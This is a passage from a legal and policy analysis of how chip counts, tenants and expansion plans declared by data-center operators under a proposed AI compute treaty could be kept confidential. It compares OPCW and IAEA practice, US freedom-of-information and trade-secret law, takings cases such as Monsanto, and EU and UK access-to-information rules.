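States dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask for a hearing before the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, with experience in fields such as dispute resolution, data security and the chemical industry. States nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from the secretariat.

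The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states, and only if both agreed to this when they referred the case. It can't make a binding decision in a dispute between a state and the OPCW, even though handling such disputes is its main task under the annex.

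The OPCW annex also exempts the organisation from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. A company that lost business because of a leak could not use the treaty to recover its losses from the OPCW. The policy leaves any compensation to states and separate agreements.

### The breach record

There is little public evidence of how often confidential information leaks. The OPCW policy requires the Director-General to report every year on breaches, alleged breaches and lost information, and the Commission must report on any disputes it has handled. There is no known published total of breaches since 1997, and the Commission is not known to have decided any disputes.

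The closest available figure covers mistakes by governments. According to the OPCW annual report, incidents of member states mishandling confidential information fell from 25 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, after the secretariat trained national officials. Such an error may not have exposed anything to an outsider, and the figure excludes mistakes by the secretariat itself.

The Commission continues to meet each year. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General opened its May 2024 meeting (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). That year, members discussed how the Commission could keep working under extraordinary circumstances.

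The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the system protects companies well. A company may never learn that a rival has seen its declaration, and its government may prefer to settle the matter privately. The policy also keeps investigations confidential, so the public might learn little about even a serious breach.

### What would work for compute

Many of the OPCW's procedures would work for compute clusters with few changes. A treaty secretariat could limit access to people who need the information, log every use of a file and notify governments before clearing new staff. It could also require secrecy agreements that last five years after staff leave, which would help fill the MIRI draft's gap on former employees. Most of the declared facts would probably lose their value within that time, though serial numbers could be an exception.

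Keeping documents on site would suit operators too. A's tenant contracts and detailed network diagrams could stay at the data center, where inspectors could examine them when they had a specific reason, and the register would need only a brief description of the interconnect. Some risk would remain because inspectors would still see the documents, but a hacker who broke into the secretariat's computers would find less.

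Replacing a company's name with a code offers some protection among thousands of chemical plants, but almost none to operator A. There are so few large operators that anyone who knows the industry in A's country could guess who runs a cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents. Codes would work better for C and the many other small clusters above the MIRI threshold. For the largest operators, the secretariat would have to restrict access to the figures themselves.

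Compute declarations would also arrive more often than the annual declarations the chemical treaty requires. In 2024, 102 states submitted declarations of their past chemical activities, but only 76 met the deadline, according to the OPCW annual report. The MIRI draft's 90-day updates and 14-day transfer notices would make delivery by hand impractical, so a compute treaty would need a secure electronic system from the start. It would also need enough staff already cleared, since a 30-day wait to clear someone new is longer than the 14-day transfer notice.

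Operator A is growing so fast that a leaked expansion plan could be partly out of date by the time the Director-General's three-month interim report was due. By then, a rival would already have had time to order chips or approach A's suppliers. An investigation could still punish the person responsible and deter others, but it would do little to restore A's advantage.

The OPCW policy lets states choose an end date for a confidentiality grade. A compute treaty could also set a default period for each type of fact, so that old chip counts didn't stay secret simply because nobody had reviewed them. Grades without an end date would suit the addresses of little-known sites better than chip counts.

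The routine sharing of declarations would be the hardest part to carry over to a compute treaty. Chemical companies also have foreign competitors, but their industry is spread across thousands of plants and many products. If a compute treaty began with the United States and China, whose AI companies compete directly, routine sharing would regularly give each government a full list of the other country's clusters, including their size and growth. The MIRI draft does not require the register to be shared automatically, so on this point it would protect companies better than the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

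The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, offers another model. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and generally forbids it to pass what it learns in one state to others. It may share specific information with staff who need it for their work and with its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, but only as far as safeguards require. A 1997 model protocol also requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, with rules on staff employment and breaches that the board approves and periodically reviews. The IAEA therefore mainly gives its members conclusions about compliance, whereas the OPCW also gives its members one another's declarations.

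A compute treaty could follow the IAEA by giving the full register only to the secretariat. Other governments would receive a finding on whether each state had complied, and perhaps a national total, given as a broad range so that operators couldn't work out one another's figures.

This arrangement would require governments to trust the secretariat more. If the United States could not see China's declarations, it could not compare them directly with its own intelligence to look for clusters China had not declared. It could give the secretariat the location of a suspected site and ask whether China had declared it, but that might reveal how the United States had found the site. Governments may therefore insist on seeing at least some of each other's declarations, even if their companies object.

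## Could declared data be obtained under freedom-of-information law?

Suppose that the United States has joined a compute treaty and that operator A has declared its 120,000 H100-equivalents to the Commerce Department. A journalist asks the department for a copy of the declaration. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who requests them, including records that private companies had to submit. Requesters don't have to give a reason, so A's main rival or a foreign company could make the same request. The Commerce Department would have to respond, though the treaty's secretariat would not, because the act doesn't apply to international bodies.

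If the department refuses, the journalist can sue, and the department must then prove that one of the act's nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers the declaration if the government has classified it. Otherwise the department would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, or Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret.

### Is a declaration confidential?

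Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, two federal appeals courts define trade secrets narrowly, requiring the information to relate directly to the process of making a product, and a judge in Oregon found that the quantity and quality of a company's ore reserves did not qualify. A chip count would probably fail for the same reason, so A would have to rely on the broader category of confidential commercial information.

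From 1974, courts usually protected information that a company had been forced to submit only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. According to the Department of Justice's summary, six justices held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The other three would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

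To meet the first condition, A would have to show how it protects its chip count. Courts look at whether a company limits internal access, marks its documents and uses confidentiality agreements. They want specific, sworn evidence from the company, and have rejected an agency's impression of how an industry treats its data. A company can also lose protection by publishing the information itself. A judge in Washington refused to protect a business's street address because the business had put it on its website. Elon Musk has announced SpaceXAI's chip count at Colossus 2, so the company would struggle to claim that the number is secret.

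Satellite estimates are a harder case because courts consider whether information is already public. But they look mainly at how the owner treats it, so an outsider's estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 probably wouldn't stop A from keeping the exact count confidential.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether a company needs an assurance of privacy to qualify for the exemption, because the grocery stores already had one. By the end of 2022, federal trial judges in Washington were treating a missing assurance as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere had assumed, without deciding, that a company needed one. The assurance can be implied, but several courts have held that a company loses the exemption if the agency announced in advance that it would release the information.

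Routine wording on a form can weaken a claim that the government promised to keep the information private. A federal judge in California found no assurance of privacy in a loan application that referred to FOIA, and read the reference as a warning that the agency might release the information. A compute declaration form would have to tell the declarant that the treaty body, and perhaps other governments, would receive its figures, so the form should also include a promise not to release them to the public.

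### Is a chip count commercial?

The journalist might do better by arguing that a chip count isn't commercial information at all. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about employee counts. A news organization had requested reports in which federal contractors broke down their workforce by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected, and the court ordered their release.

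One of the contractors, Allied Universal, sells hours of work by security guards. The Labor Department argued that the number of guards showed how many hours the company could supply. The court found the connection to the company's sales too indirect, because the number of guards was only one of several factors and the reports didn't include their schedules, wages or work locations.

A requester could make the same argument about A. A cloud company sells hours of chip time much as Allied Universal sells hours of guard time, and nobody can calculate the cloud company's sales from its chip count alone. Even the earlier estimate of A's training capacity needed more than the chip count.

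A would probably still win, especially if it submitted evidence linking its chip count to its output or prices. The Ninth Circuit listed inventories, customers' identities and supply chains as commercial information, and cited with approval a case that protected the number and types of animals a company had imported. Chips that A buys from a supplier seem closer to imported animals than to employees. But the Ninth Circuit's decision does give a requester an argument for disclosure. Requesters can sue where they live or in Washington, so a journalist in California could choose a court that must follow the Ninth Circuit.

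A's tenants and expansion plans are safer from disclosure. Courts have often treated customer lists as commercial, and the Ninth Circuit noted that the exemption can cover existing transactions and forecasts of future ones.

Exemption 4 may not protect inspection results, because it doesn't cover information that the government generates itself. According to the Department of Justice guide, the Ninth Circuit has held that inspectors' observations of raisins at a company's plant counted as information from the company. A New York judge reached the opposite conclusion about the government's own tests of hearing aids. If an American agency received inspection data on A, courts might treat measurements of A's power use like the raisin observations, and the results of rerunning A's workloads at a treaty facility more like the hearing-aid tests. Declarations by foreign operators would be easier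 to protect, since courts have counted foreign government agencies among the "persons" who can supply information.

### The harm test after 2016

Congress added another condition in 2016. An agency can now withhold information under most exemptions, including Exemption 4, only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The rule didn't affect the grocery case because the newspaper had made its request years earlier.

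In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a science writer asked for documents that Sarepta Therapeutics had submitted to win approval for a drug. The Food and Drug Administration released about 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the company's clinical study reports. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the relevant harm is harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, and found that the agency had shown it. A federal judge in California had earlier taken the view, more favorable to companies, that loss of secrecy is itself the harm. Some judges in Washington have also asked whether disclosure would discourage others from submitting similar information. That concern carries less weight when the law compels companies to report, although they might still report less fully.

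The harm test makes part of the old requirement relevant again, though an agency no longer has to show that the competitive harm would be substantial. The agency should easily be able to show harm from releasing A's current chip count and its plan to double capacity, because a rival could act on them at once. It might not be able to show harm from releasing a two-year-old chip count, so a journalist who lost the first case could wait and request the same declaration again.

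### Exemption 3 and the chemical weapons statute

A secrecy statute that qualifies under Exemption 3 would avoid most of these arguments. The 2016 harm test doesn't apply, and the agency has to show only that the statute qualifies and covers the record. To qualify, the statute must leave officials no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or identify the types of matter to withhold.

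To qualify under Exemption 3, a statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also "specifically cite" the paragraph of FOIA that contains the exemption, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3), according to the Department of Justice. Congress added the rule because of widespread concern that the growing number of secrecy statutes would lead agencies to withhold too much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws*. A compute statute that ordered officials to keep declarations secret but omitted the citation would not qualify.

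The United States wrote a suitable exemption for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. Section 6744 in title 22 of the U.S. Code bars release under FOIA of confidential business information that the government acquires under the treaty or the law implementing it. The government can still share the information with:

- the OPCW secretariat and other member states, as the treaty requires
- a congressional committee with jurisdiction, if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing
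- other federal agencies that need it to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law"
- courts and other bodies in legal proceedings, with as much confidentiality as the case allows

If Congress copied these exceptions for compute, antitrust officials could read a company's declaration when investigating that company or one of its competitors. Members of Congress may not disclose what they receive unless the law allows it, but the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate.

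Section 6744 also requires the government to disclose information when it determines that disclosure is in the national interest. The government must normally give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing. At least ten days before the planned release, it must tell the company whether it still intends to release the information. It can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it, so the company might learn of a release only afterwards.

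Current or former federal officials who knowingly make a forbidden disclosure face up to five years in prison, a fine and forfeiture of property. The section also covers OPCW employees, although their immunity could prevent prosecution.

Section 6744 cites section 552(a), which contains the general duty to release records, but not section 552(b)(3). The omission doesn't affect the chemical law, because Congress passed it 11 years before the rule requiring that citation. A compute law that copied section 6744 word for word today would not qualify for Exemption 3.

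### Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act

BIS planned to protect its cluster reports under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which applies when a company asks for confidential treatment or the President considers the information confidential. The section probably qualifies under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, since only the President can lift the secrecy and the section predates the 2009 requirement that such statutes cite the exemption, but it is poorly suited to a treaty.

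| | Section 6744 (chemical weapons) | Section 705(d) (defense production) |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Confidential business information acquired under the treaty or its implementing law | Information obtained under section 705, if the company requests secrecy or the President considers it confidential |
| Sharing with a treaty body | Required where the treaty calls for it | No express permission |
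| Ground for public release | National interest | Withholding would be contrary to the national defense |
| Notice to the company | Usually 30 days, with a right to a hearing | None in the section |
| Maximum prison term for a leak | Five years | One year |
| Expiry | None | Expires with most of the act unless Congress renews it |

Under section 705(d), the President might have to make a national-defense finding before officials could send A's declaration to the secretariat. A treaty that required an update every 90 days would need a more routine procedure.

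The Defense Production Act's expiry date is a more immediate problem. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group. Congress later set a new expiry date of 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The service's 2025 report of the same title lists four sections that don't expire, and section 705 is not among them. In June 2026, Representative Palmer proposed extending the Act to 2031 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), but it is unclear whether Congress has renewed it.

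A lapse would stop the government from using section 705 to demand new reports, but its effect on reports already in government files is less certain. In the closest precedent, *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), a federal appeals court let the Commerce Department keep export-license information secret even though the export law protecting it had lapsed, because the court concluded that Congress wanted the protection to continue. Another court might not reach that conclusion about a different statute, and A would prefer not to depend on its doing so.

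### How operator A could stop a release

Before releasing business information that might fall under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies normally have to notify the company and let it object. A company that had declared a cluster would need to respond to that notice. In a case over federal contractors' workforce reports, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object, and in court it defended withholding only the rest.

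If the journalist sues, A can ask to join the case, as Sarepta did. This is especially useful if the government becomes less willing to keep the data secret. The Department of Agriculture declined to appeal after losing the grocery case in the trial court, so a trade association for the stores joined the case and appealed on its own, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The association eventually won in the Supreme Court.

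The government's willingness to withhold the data still mattered. The newspaper argued that a win for the association would not help the stores, because the Department of Agriculture could choose to release the data anyway. The Supreme Court let the association continue because disclosure would probably cause the stores some financial injury and the government had clearly said it would not release the data unless a court ordered it to. A would be in a weaker position if its own government wanted to publish.

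In that situation, A could bring a reverse-FOIA suit. FOIA exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to, so A couldn't rely on Exemption 4 alone. It would argue that the release was arbitrary or illegal under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Companies often cite the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that restricts what federal officials may disclose. Courts generally review the evidence the agency had when it decided, so A would need to include its strongest evidence in its original objection. It would also need to quickly seek an order blocking the release, because winning later wouldn't make the chip count secret again.

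### State and local records

The US Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. State and local governments have their own public-records laws, and these governments hold many documents about a company's data center, including building permits, air-quality permits and sometimes water and power bills. A federal exemption for the declaration wouldn't automatically protect those documents.

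In 2021 *The Oregonian* newspaper asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google runs several data centers, how much water the company used. The city refused, claiming that the figure was a trade secret. Oregon's public records law exempts trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure, and the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records. The city sued to overturn the order, and Google paid the city's legal costs. After 13 months the city settled and released the figures, which showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years and reached more than a quarter of the city's total.

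The settlement set no legal precedent, but it shows how a company can lose control of a figure it has given to a local government. With Google's support, the city resisted disclosure for more than a year, then released the data. Water use can help a rival estimate the size of a data center, although the calculation depends heavily on the cooling system. A confidentiality agreement with the city probably wouldn't have helped, since a local government generally can't use a contract to avoid its duties under a state records law.

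State laws can also make it harder than federal law does for companies to keep their records confidential. New York's general exemption for business records other than trade secrets applies only if disclosure would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. Illinois requires that the company claimed confidentiality and that disclosure would cause competitive harm. Both tests are closer to the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court rejected for the federal law than to the test it adopted.

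State laws on advanced AI offer limited protection against disclosure of cluster declarations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, exempts reports of serious safety incidents and companies' assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally from the state's public-records law, but neither exemption covers cluster declarations. New York's RAISE Act lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but this doesn't settle whether the government must release a complete version it holds when someone requests it. A state that wanted cluster declarations would therefore need a separate exemption for them.

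### The European Union

If the European Commission held A's declaration, Regulation 1049/2001 would govern any request for it. The Regulation requires EU institutions to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". A requester can therefore win even if A proves that disclosure would hurt it. An American court applying Exemption 4 doesn't weigh that harm against the benefit to the public.

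The regulation's exceptions for public security, defense and international relations are stronger because a public interest in disclosure cannot override them. The Commission could use them to protect the address of a vulnerable site or information supplied by a foreign government. A's commercial plans would be harder to fit under these exceptions.

A company can go to the EU courts to challenge a decision to release its documents, but it has to explain in detail how their release would cause harm. The drug company PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. The agency had removed some passages, but PTC wanted to keep the whole report secret. The EU's highest court ruled against it in 2020. A cluster operator could face the same difficulty if it claimed that every line of its declaration was confidential.

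Environmental law could also give the public access to some declared data. Special EU rules implement the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, and bind both EU institutions and national authorities. Under these rules, authorities can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. The EU's highest court has interpreted "emissions" broadly, to include foreseeable releases as well as measured ones. Exhaust from A's backup generators would clearly count. A chip count normally would not, and electricity use is less clear, because most of the resulting pollution occurs at power plants. The EU nevertheless promises to keep individual data centers' reported energy figures confidential.

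Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules would suit a register, but they cover only information obtained under the AI Act, which does not require operators to declare their clusters. A compute law would need to extend Article 78 or include a similar article. It would also need to specify how the confidentiality duty fits with Regulation 1049/2001, since Article 78 does not expressly override requests for documents.

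### The United Kingdom

Two exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 could protect declared data. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would prejudice commercial interests, but the authority holding the data can withhold it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 covers information that someone else gave the authority in confidence. It has no separate public-interest test, but courts consider the public interest when deciding whether disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence.

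Section 44 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act is the closest equivalent to Exemption 3 of the US act. It exempts information whose disclosure another law prohibits, without a public-interest test. Britain's chemical weapons law contains such a prohibition. According to *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), that law allows disclosure without consent only for listed purposes, such as carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, investigating crimes or dealing with a public emergency, and an illegal disclosure can lead to two years in prison. Parliament could write a similar clause for compute declarations.

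A clause prohibiting disclosure wouldn't block every request, because the Environmental Information Regulations 2004 override other legal prohibitions on releasing environmental information. Authorities can still rely on the regulations' own exception for commercial confidentiality, but they must weigh the public interest, and they can't use the exception to withhold information on emissions.

British courts interpret "environmental information" broadly. In a 2017 case about the smart meter program, the Court of Appeal applied the Environmental Information Regulations to a review of the program's communications system because the wider program would affect the environment. A requester could make a similar argument about a declaration for a 100-megawatt data center. The argument might fail for serial numbers, but it would be reasonable for power capacity and perhaps for planned expansion.

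### Wording for a compute statute

An American statute could close most of the gaps with a few provisions:

- **Citation.** It should state that declarations are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5. This would meet the 2009 rule and avoid the foreseeable-harm test.
- **Information covered.** It should list the protected facts, including chip counts, interconnects, tenants and expansion plans, so that courts wouldn't have to decide whether each one was commercial. The list should include inspection results and foreign declarations. It should also cover any total that would let a reader work out one operator's figures.
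- **Permitted recipients.** It should allow routine transfers to the secretariat and access for congressional committees. Other agencies could receive a declaration for specified purposes, which would be narrower than the chemical law's reference to "any other law".
- **Notice and appeal.** Officials should have to notify an operator before any discretionary public release and wait for a court to rule if the operator sues. Tanzman and Kellman suggested a similar delay for chemical declarations, on the condition that it did not interfere with a state's reports to the OPCW.
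- **State and local copies.** It should override state records laws for any declaration that federal officials share with a state or city. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 already does this for information that companies voluntarily give the federal government about vital systems.
- **Duration.** The protection should continue for existing declarations even if the reporting program expires. It could end sooner for chip counts than for addresses.

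The provision on state copies would not have kept Google's water use secret, because the city of The Dalles collected that figure itself. Congress could try to override local records laws for water and power data as well, but that would hide information residents need when a data center competes with them for water and power. A narrower rule could protect only the details that a utility received for the compute register.

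A European or British law would need different wording. It could prohibit officials from disclosing declarations and state that this prohibition overrides the general access-to-information law. But withholding emissions data as a commercial secret would conflict with the Aarhus Convention. Governments could collect generator emissions and other environmental data on a separate form, which they could release without redacting a company's chip count and expansion plans.

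## What does trade-secret law protect once the state holds the data?

Trade-secret law lets an operator sue people who steal or misuse its valuable business information. Trade-secret rights don't exempt the operator from reporting that information to the government. In the United States, the operator can sometimes claim compensation if the government publishes the information, but the claim depends largely on what the government promised when it collected the data.

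### The legal test

Most countries define a trade secret in similar terms because they belong to the World Trade Organization, whose TRIPS Agreement sets minimum standards for intellectual property. Article 39, which Taiwan's patent office reprints in TIPO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, sets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it.
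- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court, and EU Directive 2016/943 use nearly the same test for what counts as a trade secret. Under the US test, it also matters whether competitors could readily work out the information by proper means. These definitions are broader than the one some courts apply under FOIA, so a chip count that doesn't meet that definition could still qualify under these laws.

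Suppose a public permit for A's site lists its power capacity as 102 megawatts, and A has announced which chips it uses. If each chip and its supporting equipment need 0.85 kilowatts, anyone can divide 102,000 by 0.85 to get 120,000 chips, and A would struggle to call that number secret. If the permit lists only backup generators, a rival can only estimate that A has between about 86,000 and 168,000 chips, and the exact count could still qualify as a trade secret. A would have to show that the exact count is worth more to a competitor than the estimate.

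Even if the exact count is a trade secret, a rival can lawfully estimate it from permits and satellite images, because American and European law both allow independent discovery.

The address of a large data center isn't a trade secret because people can see the building. Operator C's address might be secret if its 4,000 H100-equivalents occupy one floor of an unmarked building, but C would still need to show that the secrecy has commercial value. The risk of an attack on the site isn't enough by itself to show this.

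A's plan to double its capacity is the easiest of these facts to protect. Suppose A has ordered another 120,000 H100-equivalents for delivery over the next year, and only a few managers, the supplier and a lender know about it, all under confidentiality agreements. No permit or satellite image shows the order, and keeping it secret stops other suppliers from raising their prices. If A's chief executive tells investors that capacity will double, the plan is no longer secret, but the supplier and delivery dates could still be secret.

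An older American definition of a trade secret, in the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, excludes information about single events, such as the amount of a secret bid. New York courts have continued to rely on it, so the expansion plan or a single chip order might be harder to protect there.

Article 39 also protects information that is secret "as a body", even if people know some of its parts. A complete list of A's sites could therefore be a trade secret even though anyone can find several of the addresses. The same reasoning would help protect a register that combined many operators' declarations.

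### Why operator A still has to report

Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement lets companies prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote's examples include breach of contract, breach of confidence and persuading someone else to commit either. A government that collects chip counts under a valid statute is doing none of these things.

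In a presentation on TRIPS, Ellen 't Hoen (2025), a lawyer who works on access to medicines, went further and argued that Article 39 does not prevent governments from forcing companies to share the know-how for making vaccines. She acknowledged that this became contentious in negotiations over the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. A compute declaration is easier to defend because A would be giving figures to a regulator, whereas a vaccine maker would be giving its methods to another manufacturer.

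TRIPS has a separate rule on data that companies submit to governments, but it covers only unpublished test data for medicines and agricultural chemicals that contain new chemical entities. The rule wouldn't protect cluster declarations, so a government would need to write protection into its own law or the compute treaty.

The American exception is in section 1833 of title 18. According to the official text on govinfo, the federal trade-secret chapter does not forbid otherwise legal actions by federal, state or local authorities, and it gives companies no right to sue over them. A therefore couldn't use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop the Commerce Department from collecting its declaration or lawfully sending it to the secretariat. The exception wouldn't cover an unlawful leak.

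The same section gives individuals immunity for certain confidential disclosures to officials, as Counsel Stack's *Exceptions to prohibitions* shows. The immunity applies when the person's only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If A illegally failed to declare a cluster, an engineer who told the government about it could rely on this immunity.

In Europe, Article 1 of Directive 2016/943 leaves in place laws that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest. It also preserves laws that require or allow authorities to release what companies have submitted. Article 3 treats the acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it.

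A company keeps its trade-secret rights against competitors after it files a declaration. If an official sells the company's expansion plan to a rival that knows, or should know, where it came from, the company can sue the rival for damages and ask a court to bar it from using the plan.

Filing with the government could also weaken A's claim that the information is secret. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their property right in a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A could reply that the law forced it to report. Its argument would be much safer if the compute statute required every recipient, including the secretariat and other governments, to keep the declaration confidential.

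### The criminal law on officials

The main general restraint on federal officials is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, which covers more than trade secrets. The Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose information they learn at work about a company's operations, equipment, confidential statistics or income, among other things, unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and the official must lose their job. The Act would probably cover A's chip count even if the count did not qualify as a trade secret.

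In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that section 1905 applies to an agency's official decisions as well as to leaks by individual employees, so the Secretary of Commerce can't make an illegal release lawful by approving it.

*Chrysler* also held that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure if it has the force of law. The Labor Department's regulations, which allowed it to release reports on government contractors' workforces, did not qualify because Congress had not given the department the necessary power. A compute statute could give BIS that power by letting it decide what to publish. A's protection would then depend on a rule that officials could later change.

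Only prosecutors can enforce section 1905 directly, because the court in *Chrysler* found that it gives companies no right to sue. A can rely on it indirectly in a reverse-FOIA suit, but only if A learns about the release in time. The section applies to people who are federal officers or employees, so it doesn't clearly cover those who have left, and it doesn't cover the secretariat's staff. The chemical weapons statute covers former federal officials, and a compute statute should too.

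### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A may also have a constitutional claim. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose if state law recognizes it as property.

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the government before it could sell them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. A 1978 law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose much of this data to the public and use it to evaluate competitors' applications. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property.

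The outcome depended on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted the data. To meet this test, a company must have had good grounds to rely on confidentiality when it made its decisions. The law had changed twice, so the court reached different conclusions for data submitted in different years.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
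|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets and the EPA accepted as such | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose much of the data | No |

For the years with no rule on disclosure, Monsanto relied on section 1905. The Supreme Court replied that a criminal penalty for unauthorized disclosure is "not a guarantee of confidentiality". It reasoned that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern, so Monsanto should have expected that the government might one day publish the data. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the pre-1972 data as a taking too.

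Although Monsanto had an explicit promise from 1972 to 1978, to win compensation it still had to show that the data were trade secrets under state law, that it had marked them when it submitted them, and that the EPA's action broke the promise. It would have had no further claim if a separate arbitration process had compensated it for the use of its data in competitors' applications.

After 1978, Monsanto applied for registrations knowing the conditions. The court reasoned that a company that voluntarily submits data in return for permission to sell its product can hardly claim a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

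The court held that the trial judge had been wrong to block the EPA from disclosing Monsanto's data, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation under the Tucker Act. A company that wins a takings case therefore gets money, usually after its secret is already public.

### Three versions of a compute statute

Suppose Congress passes a compute statute that forbids officials to release declarations to anyone except the secretariat. Operator A declares its 120,000 H100-equivalents and its plan for 240,000, and marks both as trade secrets. Six months later Congress changes the law and the Commerce Department publishes the declarations. A would have a strong claim over the expansion plan because it filed the plan under an explicit promise of confidentiality. It would have a weaker claim over anything it declared after the change.

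Compensation would be hard to calculate. If suppliers used the published plan to charge 2% more on A's $3.9 billion expansion, A would pay an extra $78 million. A court would have to decide how much of that reflected the secret's lost market value. If the department waited two years before publishing, A would already have built the expansion, and the plan might be worth almost nothing.

If the statute contained no rule on disclosure, A could cite section 1905, but under *Monsanto* that probably wouldn't be enough. A could argue that its case differs from Monsanto's because data centers have a much shorter history of regulation than pesticides. But by the time Congress passed a compute statute, AI would probably have been a matter of public concern for years.

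A would have the weakest claim under a statute that warned operators that the government might publish their declarations. Even so, *Monsanto* might not settle the case. Monsanto chose to apply for registrations, whereas A would have to declare a cluster it had already built, and might be able to avoid reporting only by shutting it down. A judge could find A's disclosure much less voluntary.

The Supreme Court gave some support to that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The court rejected the government's comparison of the growers to Monsanto because selling raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides, is not a special government benefit. A would argue that running computers is more like selling raisins. The government would reply that clusters above the treaty's threshold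 are dangerous enough to be compared with pesticides, especially if operators need a license.

The statute could also promise too much. If it promised complete secrecy but the treaty required the United States to share declarations with other governments, A could claim that the sharing broke the promise. The statute should name every permitted recipient and every ground for release, so that A knows the limits before it files.

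### Later cases on forced disclosure

Courts have reached different results since *Monsanto*. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them on public-health grounds. The judges in the majority disagreed about some of the reasoning but treated the threat to the companies' secret recipes as an unconstitutional taking. A recipe probably stays secret longer than a chip count, so A would find it harder to show the same loss.

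An Oregon drug-pricing law fared better in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The law requires drug manufacturers to send the state information about prices and costs. They can mark it as a trade secret, but the state can still publish it if the public interest requires it. Oregon had received thousands of trade-secret claims and had never used this power. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, argued that every use of it would be a taking unless the state paid compensation at the same time.

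The Ninth Circuit agreed that the trade secrets were property but rejected the claim that publishing them would always be a taking. A court would have to consider the economic loss, the company's expectations and the nature of the government's action in each case. The judges found that drug companies should expect less secrecy because their industry has a long history of regulation. A could argue that data centers have no comparable history, but under this ruling it would probably have to wait until the government decided to publish its data and then prove its loss.

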